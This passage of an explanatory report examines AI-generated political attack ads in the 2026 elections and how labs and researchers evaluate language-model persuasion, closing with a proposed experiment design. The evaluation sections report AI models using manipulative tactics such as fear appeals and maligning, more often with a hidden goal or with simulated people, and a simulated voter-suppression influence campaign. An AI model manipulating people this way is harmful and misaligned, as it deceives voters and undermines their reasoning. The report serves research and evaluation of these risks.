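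Part of this growth is real, since 20 of the 33 ads in the May count first ran in April or later. But part of it probably comes from a better search. In May the project's coders had only just started reviewing ads and were behind on recent ones. By September they were also looking for AI visuals other than deepfakes. Some of the 131 ads added between May and September could therefore have been running in the spring.

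As of May, the AI ads also accounted for only about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns and groups had spent on advertising in congressional and governors' races.

All of these counts are too low. No federal rule requires campaigns to label AI content, and many states don't require it either, so the project relies on news reports, disclaimers and what its coders can spot. It catches obvious deepfakes, such as one from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back as the candidate holds a pile of cash. The coders couldn't detect AI use in an ad that was written by a language model but filmed with real actors.

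The disclaimer rate is probably too high for the same reason. A search for disclaimers finds labeled ads, but an unlabeled ad gets on the list only if it looks artificial or a reporter writes about it. The share of ads with disclaimers fell from 48 percent in May to 31 percent in September, which may mean that campaigns became less open about AI or that the coders got better at finding unlabeled ads.

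The count covers only video ads, so it also leaves out most of what Democrats did with AI. Shuham reports that Democratic campaigns largely avoided synthetic video but used AI behind the scenes, for instance to draft fundraising emails as soon as news broke. About 200 campaigns used CampSight, a tool that monitors chatbots' answers to voters' questions about candidates and suggests ways to improve them. A candidate like Lind could use it defensively, to find out that a chatbot was repeating Ortiz's false charge about the donation.

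### How many were attacks

The May and September releases sort the ads by party and disclaimer but not by tone, so they can't show how many were attacks. News stories include examples of both attack ads and self-promotion. In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger's ads showed his opponents firing guns wildly and fighting each other, and Burt Jones released an entirely AI-generated ad in which Rick Jackson shoveled money into a furnace. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes candidates who used AI to glorify themselves. Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman, and California gubernatorial candidate Steve Hilton appeared as a gladiator. In Texas, Jasmine Crockett used AI to make a crowd look bigger.

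Counting the attacks on the project's list would not show what share of AI ads are attacks, because attacks may be easier to detect. Suppose campaigns made 200 AI attack ads and 200 AI positive ads. Coders catch 60 percent of the attacks, because the opponent is visibly doing something absurd, but only 20 percent of the positive ads, where AI may only have brightened a background. The list would then contain 120 attacks and 40 positive ads, so attacks would make up three-quarters of the list but only half of the AI ads made.

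Even an accurate share of AI ads that criticize an opponent would suggest that AI favors attack only if it were clearly higher than the share among ads that the same kinds of sponsors made without AI in the same races. In the 2024 airings counted at the start of the report, when campaigns used almost no AI video, about 29 percent of candidates' own ads were pure attacks and 37 percent were contrast ads. It would therefore be normal if two-thirds of the AI ads that candidates ran in 2026 criticized an opponent.

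A higher share would also be evidence about what campaigns find useful, which isn't the same as what persuades voters. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, thought the ad about Brown showed how much a campaign could do by placing an opponent in a scene that makes its message clear. That fits the cost argument at the start of the report, since Brown would not have agreed to perform the party scene.

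### Why use and election results don't measure persuasion

Campaigns have reasons to make AI ads even if the ads win no votes. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, from the blog FiftyPlusOne, speculates that Pratt's videos were aimed less at Los Angeles voters than at online influencers who already liked him. Such videos can bring a candidate followers and donations from across the country. Most of the donors can't vote in Los Angeles, but their money might pay for other ads that do persuade people.

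Election results are no better as a measure of whether AI attacks work. Talarico won in Texas despite the deepfakes, and Republicans, who paid for most of the AI ads, had a bad year. But Massie, another target, lost his primary in Kentucky. Both results had other obvious causes. In Kentucky, for example, Gallrein had Trump's endorsement, and the two sides spent $33 million on the contest.

Judging whether the AI ads helped requires estimating how each race would have ended without them, because attacks can help a candidate who still loses, as in the earlier example of a trailing candidate. Comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't gives little evidence in 2026, because nearly all the heavy users belonged to one party and faced the same national swing.

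Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR story published after the election, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have much left to try. The strategists could hold that opinion, after what the story calls bruising losses, whether the ads did nothing, backfired or helped slightly. To support the title's claim, a researcher would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads. The ordinary ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied in 2020 moved vote choice by about 1 point in surveys and probably far less on television. Effects of that size from AI ads would not be visible in election returns, even if they decided a very close race.

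### Harm to the target

Experiments show more clearly how fake videos affect the target, though most predate the realistic video of 2026. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) made a fake video of a Dutch Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion and tested it in an experiment with 278 people. Viewers liked the politician less than a control group did. Their opinion of his party didn't change overall, but it fell among the small group the video was designed to offend.

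The experiment shows that a deepfake can hurt its target, but not that it hurts more than the same charge in another form. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested that with 5,750 Americans. Up to half of them found fake videos of public officials credible, but they found fake audio and text headlines just as credible, and the videos changed their feelings no more than the audio and text did. So video may add little to an attack once someone has noticed it. But people may be more likely to notice a video, and newer fakes look much better than the ones in that study.

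Telling viewers that a video is fake doesn't fully protect the target. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that bad feelings about a candidate can persist even after viewers recognize a fake. This resembles the belief echoes that Thorson found with written charges. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports a similar effect on judgments of guilt. In three experiments, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including people who had read a warning and believed it. The researchers caution that the task design may explain part of this effect. Participants also didn't know the people in the videos, whereas Talarico is familiar to Texans.

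If knowing that a video is fake doesn't undo the harm, disclaimers do little to protect the target. The disclaimer in Paxton's ad was small text at the bottom of the screen that many viewers probably never read. Those who did could still have gotten the impression that Talarico disrespects the Bible.

### Backlash against the sponsor

Disclaimers seem to matter more for the candidate who runs the ad. In 2024, researchers at New York University tested the labels that some states require on AI-made political ads and found that labels on attack ads hurt the sponsor. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) covers research on Michigan's and Florida's labels. Michigan requires a label describing the ad as "manipulated", but only for deceptive uses of AI, while Florida requires a label mentioning artificial intelligence for every use.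 People didn't assume AI was involved unless the label mentioned it. Those who saw the Michigan label, or no label, generally guessed that the makers had used something like video editing.

A test like this isolates the effect of the label because the ad stays the same. The older meta-analyses instead measured backlash against the attack itself. The test doesn't show exactly what viewers dislike, since someone who reads "manipulated" may think less of the sponsor for being dishonest without objecting to AI.

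The results also help explain why so few sponsors disclose their use of AI. If a label reduces support for the sponsor and viewers don't suspect AI without one, a campaign that can legally leave it out has good reason to do so. The target can then tell voters about the AI use instead. Talarico did this in his warehouse ad, which might have caused some of the backlash that a prominent disclaimer would have caused. This reply is easy to make because the target doesn't have to disprove anything. But like a label, it may lower voters' opinion of Paxton without repairing their opinion of Talarico.

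Polls suggest that voters would severely punish the sponsors of deceptive AI-generated attack ads, but they may overstate the effect. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit associated with political consultants, about nine in ten said it was completely unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI. But respondents didn't have to give up a preferred candidate or party to say so, and people often vote for candidates who do things they call unacceptable.

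*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) uses a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans to test whether people penalize parties for using AI deceptively. People disliked most uses of AI in campaigns and objected most strongly to deception. Learning that a party had used AI deceptively did not substantially lower its favorability, but it made people more willing to stop the development of AI.

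Both results can be right. Opinions of the national parties, like opinions of Trump in the fact-check experiments, may be too firm for one deception to change. An AI label is therefore probably a greater risk to a new candidate like Ortiz than to a national party.

Dislike of AI could also hurt positive ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. If this carries over to politics, AI would cost Ortiz something even in an ad about reopening the hospital. The table shows how to separate this cost from backlash against attacks, using invented changes in Ortiz's rating:

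| | Made without AI | Made openly with AI | Cost of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ad | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| Attack on Lind | −1 | −4 | 3 |

Voters' dislike of AI makes the positive ad 1 point less effective. If they disliked it equally in an attack, Ortiz would lose 2 points in total from the AI attack. Ortiz loses 4, so the other 2 come from using AI specifically to attack, perhaps because voters see a fake video of Lind as cheating. This extra penalty reduces the attack advantage by 2 points unless the AI attack also does at least 2 points more damage to Lind than an ordinary one.

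Each of the experiments above covers only part of this question. Dobber and colleagues measured the damage to a target but did not identify a rival as the video's maker, so no rival could suffer a backlash. The label test found harm to sponsors, and the party experiments found little. Subtracting one result from another would not give a reliable net effect, as with the separate averages in the meta-analyses.

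### When voters doubt real footage

Walker also reports a worry that voters will start to dismiss real footage as fake, which would help some targets of attacks even if they don't use AI themselves. Suppose Ortiz has a genuine recording of Lind promising a hospital chain to close the county hospital. If 90 percent of voters would once have believed it but only 60 percent do now, Ortiz's most damaging true attack has lost a third of the voters who would have believed it.

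Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians can exploit such doubts in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, people read about real political scandals, and some also read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the evidence was a written report, this false claim raised support for the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. It mostly failed when the evidence was a video. The experiments took place before lifelike fakes became common in campaign ads, so video may be less effective against such claims today.

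Some voters are more likely than others to doubt a real recording. When Barari and colleagues asked people to tell real videos from deepfakes, party loyalty made a large difference to their accuracy on the real ones but not on the fakes. Lind's supporters might therefore be the first to reject Ortiz's genuine recording, while undecided voters wait for a newspaper to verify it. Doubt can also hurt an honest target. If Ortiz edits a clip to make Lind appear to promise the closure, Lind can release the full recording, but some voters will doubt that too.

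## What current persuasion evaluations of language models measure

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well AI can change voters' minds. AI companies and governments also test models to find out whether someone could use them to manipulate people on a large scale. A model could do alarmingly well on such a test without favoring attack, for instance by being equally good at smearing Lind and at inventing achievements for Ortiz.

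### Ratings of how persuasive a text seems

In the simplest kind of test, people read a model's arguments and rate how persuasive they seem. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classified political persuasion by its o1 model as a medium risk in 2024. They object that a message's ratings rarely correlate with how much it changes attitudes.

Ratings could be especially misleading about attacks, because people who find an attack distasteful may give it a low rating even if it works on them. Suppose raters give Ortiz's hospital attack 4 out of 10 and the positive ad 7, but an experiment would show a net effect of +3 for the attack and +2 for the positive ad. A company with only the ratings would wrongly conclude that its model was better at positive ads. Ratings may also overstate how well rebuttals work, since a paid rater reads a detailed explanation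 to the end and a voter may not.

In a 2024 test, Anthropic asked people how much they agreed with a claim, such as that colleges shouldn't pay athletes, before and after they read an argument about it. Chen and colleagues have doubts about the test's comparison of AI and human writers because repeat participants were much more common among those who read human arguments, and because the analysis compared arguments about different claims.

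### Simulated voters

A model can also play the person being persuaded. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and a chatbot that played someone with a decision to make. Gemini's instructions were only to help in some conversations and to argue for a set position in others, where it could choose from a list of manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both sets of instructions.

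Simulations make it practical to run thousands of exchanges in which Ortiz attacks, Lind replies and Ortiz answers back. But a simulated voter's change of mind is only a prediction of how real voters would respond. If the model playing the voter always drops a charge once someone disproves it, Lind's rebuttal will seem to repair all the damage, and the test will miss any belief echo. The AI persuader may also behave differently with simulated voters than with real ones. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that an AI used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real people.

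One of Anthropic's simulations comes closer to a contest. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model had to run an influence campaign against opposition on a simulated social media platform with moderation. In one scenario, the goal was to suppress voting with a fake grassroots movement. Anthropic tested a version of the model that had received less training in avoiding harm, to measure the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

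Including opposition improves an evaluation, since an attack that works only when nobody answers it is less useful to a campaign. The result still depends on how good the simulated opponents are. A strong model may defeat weak ones only because it is the better model, as when only one candidate has AI. A campaign that runs smoothly on a simulated platform also may not discourage any real voters from voting.

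### Whether a model will try

Other tests measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion when asked. Akbulut and colleagues cite one benchmark, PersuSafety, which tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. Outside testers sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the responses were overtly harmful.

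Such tests can reveal an imbalance that persuasion experiments would miss. Suppose a model fulfills 95% of campaigns' requests for positive ads, 90% of requests for rebuttals and only 60% of requests for attacks. Even if its attacks were very persuasive, the model would give attackers less help than defenders. The imbalance would matter less if attackers could easily switch to another model, as they could have in the conspiracy experiments.

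A model that refused all manipulation could still write honest attacks, and it would refuse dishonest messages whether they attacked an opponent or promoted a candidate. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. Under this definition, Ortiz's accurate criticism of Lind's hospital vote is rational persuasion. The false charge about the donation and a false boast about Ortiz's record are both manipulation.

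Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to count manipulative tactics in Gemini 3 Pro's conversations with real people about public policy. The tactics include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning", which is the closest to an attack. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt were the most common.

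### Randomized studies of attitude change

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether manipulation works. Their nine experiments covered policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the policy experiments, people rated a proposal from 0 to 100. Some then turned over cards with arguments for one side, and others discussed the proposal with Gemini, which argued for one side either with or without instructions to manipulate. Afterward, people could sign a petition and donate part of their pay to an organization that shared their final view. (The researchers had invented the organization, and told participants so at the end.)

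Both versions of the AI changed beliefs about policy more often than the cards did, and made more people willing to sign a petition. The AI did not reliably increase donations. The manipulative version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other version, but their effects on policy beliefs did not detectably differ. It had some advantage in the other areas, such as changing people's minds about supplements more often.

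Among companies' published tests, this is probably the closest to a comparison of harsh and mild messages. The results show no sign that harsher persuasion works better in politics, but the instructions covered several tactics at once, and their effects may have canceled out. Maligning was associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. As in the election conversations, these correlations are weak evidence because the AI chose when to use each tactic.

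The experiments' results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of changing sides are the share of people who change divided by the share who don't. Suppose 20 percent change sides after reading the cards and 30 percent after talking to the AI. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. But the cards were also written to persuade people. If only 5 percent would have changed sides with nothing to read, the AI's full effect is 25 percentage points, while the comparison with the cards shows only 10.

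The results also differed by country. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate, so a test in one country may not predict how voters in another will react.

Researchers outside the model companies have varied the style of persuasion more directly. The 2025 study of 19 models, led by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned the AI one of eight rhetorical strategies. Chen and colleagues report that the most effective strategy, using information, beat a plain instruction to persuade by 2.26 percentage points. That comparison can show which style of argument works best, but the conversations were about policy issues and had no opposing candidate.

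### Tone, candidates and replies

A test of attack advantage needs attacks and positive messages assigned at random, opinions of both candidates, and in some versions a reply. The table shows how close the main experiments with real people come:

| Experiment | What it compared | Candidates | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Cards, a persuasive AI and an AI told to manipulate | None | None |
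| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Cards and an AI offered manipulative tactics | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | An unrelated video, a human advocate or ad, and a chatbot | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Models, instructions and sides of an issue | None | None |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Chatbots backing Harris or Trump | Two, on one shared scale | None |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | An AI promoting or refuting a theory | None | A correction after promotion |

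According to their published methods, none of these experiments randomly assigned participants to either an attack on a candidate or a comparable positive message. None measured opinions of a message's sponsor and its target separately. Only the conspiracy experiments followed persuasion with a correction, and they did not involve candidates.

### What counts as too persuasive

Google DeepMind uses its tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "exploratory" critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe, large-scale harm. The framework gives no number for "substantially". It introduces a lower warning tier for some other dangers, such as biological weapons,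 but not for manipulation.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical level. In Google DeepMind's test with 610 people, the model changed beliefs and behavior more than cards did on most measures, but not detectably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the company's alert thresholds, whose values the report does not give. If the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the two models, the test could easily have missed a gap of less than about 10 percentage points in the share who changed their minds. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 with Gemini 4.

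A threshold based on total persuasive power would not detect an attack advantage even if the company published a number. Suppose one model's attacks and positive messages each have a net effect of +10, while another model's attacks have a net effect of +3 and its positive messages +1. The first model is more likely to cross the threshold, even though only the second model's attacks are more effective than its positive messages.

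The framework also assumes that social defenses against large-scale misuse are viable, which is partly why it recommends only moderate security against theft of a highly manipulative model. The evidence on corrections partly supports this assumption, provided the corrections reach people. But the company's own experiments can't test it, because nobody in them replies to the AI.

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. In April 2025 it moved persuasion out of this system. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the system now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. A false attack on the final weekend of a campaign arguably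 meets the last one, since a correction published after the election can't change the vote.

The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's view that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and finds the company's case for the change unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that persuasion might now become a broader social and regulatory issue or part of OpenAI's other rules. The seven-point safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as cyberattacks, alignment and monitoring, but not persuasion.

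OpenAI now deals with persuasion partly by restricting political campaigns' use of its tools and by investigating influence operations. A restriction on campaigning covers attacks, positive messages and rebuttals, but it could still favor attackers. A candidate's campaign has a reputation to protect, so it is more likely to obey the rule than an anonymous group attacking the candidate.

Other developers and regulators still treat manipulation as a major risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess. A sample safety framework by the AI evaluation group METR (2025) includes it among four main categories of systemic risk, or risk of large-scale harm to society.

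Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. The Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". That standard, too, concerns harm to people, not which candidate gains. Researchers also can't test it directly, because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical.

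### Getting voters to engage

In an evaluation, people talk to the chatbot because researchers pay them to. A campaign first has to persuade voters to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues built their 2025 study around the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. They argue that most AI evaluations measure only acceptance. The total effect depends on both:

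total effect = people reached × share who engage × effect per engaged person

To find out how many people would chat with an AI about politics, researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting them to do so. The first set of ads cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second set offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

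The table uses the assumptions behind the cost estimates at the start of the report. Both messages have a lasting effect of 5 points in a survey, but outside it the chatbot keeps all of that effect and a video ad only a hundredth. For 100,000 people, the totals are:

| | People reached | Share who engage | Effect per engaged person | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100,000 | 0.9% | 5 points | 45 |
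| Video ad that viewers can't skip | 100,000 | 100% | 0.05 points | 50 |

The ad persuades slightly more people in total, even though the chatbot has a hundred times as much effect on each person who engages with it. If the ad kept 14 percent of its survey effect, as the median expert expected, it would persuade 700 people. The chatbot's total may also be too high, because the people who came from Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid survey participants. Newer models have outperformed campaign ads in surveys, but campaigns would still have to find people willing to talk to them.

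The chatbot still cost less per person persuaded under the same assumptions, so Ortiz's choice should depend on whether the campaign will first run out of money or of voters to reach. In a small district, the campaign may be able to afford ads for everyone.

Attacks and positive messages could also differ in how many people engage with them. Suppose a conversation about Lind's hospital vote gains Ortiz 3 net points and one about the reopening plan gains 4. If the invitations reach equally many people, the attack does better in total only if over a third more people accept its invitation. Negative wording alone probably wouldn't make that much difference, since each negative word in Upworthy's headlines raised clicks by only 2.3 percent. The attack might still do better in total if a feed showed it to many more people.

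The formula also leaves out people who see the invitation but never start a conversation, who made up nearly 99 percent of the audience in the paid Meta test. An invitation that reads "Why did Lind close your hospital?" is an attack even if no conversation follows. A net shift of 0.05 points among these people would add about 50 net votes per 100,000 people, possibly more than the conversations add. The invitation could also cause backlash among people who never see Ortiz's evidence.

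Lind has the same problem with a rebuttal. Suppose a conversation with Lind's chatbot repairs 80 percent of the attack's damage to a person, but only 1 percent of the people who saw the attack start one. The chatbot then repairs 0.8 percent of the total damage. A short ad that repairs 10 percent of the damage to each viewer and reaches 60 percent of the attack's audience repairs 6 percent of the total. The chatbot would still score higher in an evaluation that tested both replies on paid participants.

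## How to test a model for an attack advantage

Each of the main AI experiments supplies part of a test for attack advantage, but nobody appears to have published a test that combines the parts. Akbulut and colleagues note that their evaluation doesn't cover people who use a model to write manipulative content, as a campaign would to make ads. A full test would need many participants but no new methods. It could start with short written ads, which are cheap to make, and then be repeated with chatbots.

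### Making the messages comparable

The researchers first invent a race and write a fact sheet about it. For Ortiz and Lind, the sheet might include the county hospital's losses of $4 million a year, Lind's rejection of a one-year state grant to cover them, and Lind's vote to close the hospital. It would also describe Ortiz's plan to reopen the hospital and the results of a similar plan in a neighboring county. Every writer, human or AI, works only from this sheet. Writers can base the attack on the rejected grant, the positive message on the reopening plan, and Lind's rebuttal on the fact that the grant would have run out after a year.

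This keeps the topic the same, but the facts on one side may still be stronger. A separate group of people can rate the bare facts for importance and credibility before anyone writes an ad. The messages should also contain about the same number of claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that held for ads, an attack with ten claims would be 1.5 points more persuasive than a positive message with five, whatever their tone.

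A word limit is enough to match the length of ads, since researchers can reject drafts that are too long. Conversations are harder because models follow length instructions only loosely. In their 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues solved this by resetting the AI's target length every day:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Researchers can control the average length of an AI's messages by adjusting the target length as they collect the sample. If the intended average is 54 words and the AI has averaged 70 over the first 40 percent of the sample, the next target is 43 words, the average the remaining messages need to bring the whole sample to 54. The same method could keep a chatbot's attacks the same average length as its positive messages.

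Attacks and positive messages should get the same number of prompts, drafts and rounds of selection. If a company's staff spend a week improving the prompt for attacks and an hour on the one for positive messages, the extra work will itself create an attack advantage. Prompts can change how persuasive a model is. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, for example, a prompt emphasizing information lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The human writers need enough time and a cash prize for the most persuasive messages, including the positive ones.

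AI messages don't have to match human ones as closely as attacks have to match positive messages. If AI writes both attacks and positive messages better than people do, the comparison described below subtracts the improvement common to both.

A closely matched test shows whether criticism itself works better, but a real campaign's best attack and best positive message may not be equally strong. To learn which kind of ad a campaign would do better to run, researchers could run a second version of the test that gives writers a longer fact sheet and lets them choose what to use.

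### Assigning people to messages

A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of 11 groups:

| What people see | Who writes it | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Control, such as a car insurance ad | – | 1 |
| Positive message | Human or AI | 2 |
| Attack | Human or AI | 2 |
| Contrast message | Human or AI | 2 |
| Attack, then rebuttal | Human or AI attacker, human or AI defender | 4 |

The last row includes all four pairings, so it covers races where only one side has AI and races where both do. For a fully fair comparison, Lind should also be able to answer Ortiz's positive message, which would add four more groups.

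All the groups should take part at the same time, because a human baseline borrowed from another study can considerably change the apparent size of AI's lead. A technical fault in Chen and colleagues' benchmark replaced the human video against a higher minimum wage with a blank page, so they had to use a human result from their earlier study. That result was 9.7 points, but fell to 5.9 when they adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

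The candidates should also swap roles, so that Ortiz is the sponsor for half the participants and Lind for the other half. Otherwise, an apparent attack advantage might only mean that Lind is easier to dislike. In experiments on policies, the side with the advantage has differed from one policy to another. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot openly argued with people about a universal basic income. It moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations when it argued against the policy and opponents by 0.22 when it argued for it. In the minimum-wage and tuition benchmark, arguments in favor had the larger effect.

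Each ad should name its sponsor, because voters can't punish Ortiz for an attack if they don't know who made it. In the main test, the ads should not mention AI. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the 2024 election experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as human or AI. But AI labels on attack ads have hurt sponsors, so a separate set of groups could see the same ads with an AI label.

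The researchers also vary when people in the rebuttal groups see Lind's reply, showing it to some immediately, some after two days and some after a week. Everyone answers the final survey on the same date. If the researchers instead surveyed each person right after the reply, people with a longer delay would have had more time to forget the attack.

The share of people who see the reply matters too. If participants don't talk to each other, the researchers can calculate the result for any share *f* from two groups:

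net effect at reach *f* = (1 − *f*) × net effect without a reply + *f* × net effect with a reply

If people discuss the ads, a reply that reaches half of them may also influence the rest. To measure this, the researchers would put participants into online discussion groups and randomly show the reply to a quarter, half or all of each group's members. In another version, they could give people an optional link to the reply. The analysis should include everyone who was offered the link, whether or not they opened it, because people who choose to read Lind's side probably liked Lind better to begin with.

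### What to ask and when

Participants rate both candidates from 0 to 100 before and after they see the messages. Several questions about each candidate are better than one, because averaging the answers cancels some of the randomness in them. Participants also say how likely they think it is that Lind could have saved the hospital, and how they would vote. The vote question should include "undecided", "would not vote", and any third candidate in the race.

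Candidate ratings can't replace a question about how people would vote, because an attack might lower Lind's rating among people who would never have voted for Lind anyway. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to persuade people to act on one of eight causes, for example by signing a real petition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to move people to political action.

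Researchers should ask participants the same questions again about a month later. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effects of attacks fade more slowly than those of positive messages, an attack that was equally persuasive at first could have the larger effect by then.

People who drop out can distort both surveys. If those most annoyed by Ortiz's attack quit, the remaining answers will understate the backlash. Dropout rates differed between groups in two of the four experiments in the contest with expert humans. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest and largest leads for AI that the missing answers could plausibly allow, and even the smallest was above zero. A test for attack advantage should report the same kind of range.

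### The estimates

For each person, let G be the rating of the sponsor minus the rating of the target. The net effect of a message is the average G among people who saw it minus the average G in the control group. The control group cancels out when the researchers subtract one net effect from another:

attack advantage = average G after the attack − average G after the positive message

The control group is still necessary to show whether both messages worked or both failed, and whether the attack caused any backlash.

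The control group also shows how much of the attack survives a rebuttal:

surviving effect = average G after the attack and rebuttal − average G in the control group

To find out whether AI favors attack, the researchers compare the attack advantage with AI to the attack advantage without it:

AI's added advantage = (AI attack − AI positive) − (human attack − human positive)

A single regression can estimate this while adjusting for the ratings people gave beforehand:

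G = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × attack + b₃ × AI × attack + b₄ × earlier G

Here AI is +0.5 for AI-written messages and −0.5 for human ones, and attack is +0.5 for attacks and −0.5 for positive messages. With this coding, b₃ is AI's added advantage and b₂ is the attack advantage averaged over human and AI writers. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used the same coding to compare how people in the United States and Britain reacted to human and AI campaigners. Researchers should name b₃ as their main result before they collect data, because with 11 groups and several outcomes, at least one comparison will probably look like an attack advantage by chance.

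### An invented set of results

The table shows what the test might find, using invented numbers. Ortiz is always listed as the sponsor. Each number is the change from the control group, in points out of 100.

| Message | Ortiz | Lind | Net effect | Belief that Lind could have saved the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human positive | +2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Human attack | −1.0 | −3.5 | +2.5 | +10 |
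| Human contrast | +0.5 | −2.5 | +3.0 | +8 |
| AI positive | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| AI attack | −2.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 | +14 |
| AI contrast | +1.0 | −2.5 | +3.5 | +10 |
| Human attack, human rebuttal | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +4 |
| Human attack, AI rebuttal | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| AI attack, human rebuttal | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | +6 |
| AI attack, AI rebuttal | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1 |

The AI attack lowers Lind's rating by 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the human attack, and convinces more people that Lind could have saved the hospital. But it has no attack advantage, because its net effect of +3.0 equals that of the AI's positive message. The human attack advantage is 2.5 − 2.0, or +0.5, so AI's added advantage is 0.0 − 0.5, or −0.5, because AI improved the positive message more than the attack.

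AI looks even less helpful to attackers once rebuttals are included. After the exchange, Ortiz is still 0.5 points ahead if both sides rely on people, but 0.5 points behind if both use AI. Switching to AI gains Ortiz 0.5 points, whether a person or AI writes the reply, but it gains Lind 1.5 points.

These figures assume that everyone sees the reply. The AI rebuttal would have to reach about 86 percent of the audience to cancel the AI attack, by the reach formula above.

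In the last row, belief in the charge is almost back to normal, but Lind is still 2 points down, which could be a belief echo. The contrast messages have the largest net effects, so a test of only attacks and positive messages would have missed Ortiz's best option.

### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends on how much people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the ads. Researchers can remove much of this variation by adjusting for the ratings people gave beforehand. The rest is the residual standard deviation, σ. For a comparison of two groups, such as AI attack and AI positive, the formula is

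people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. If σ is 12 points and δ is 1 point, each group needs about 2,260 people.

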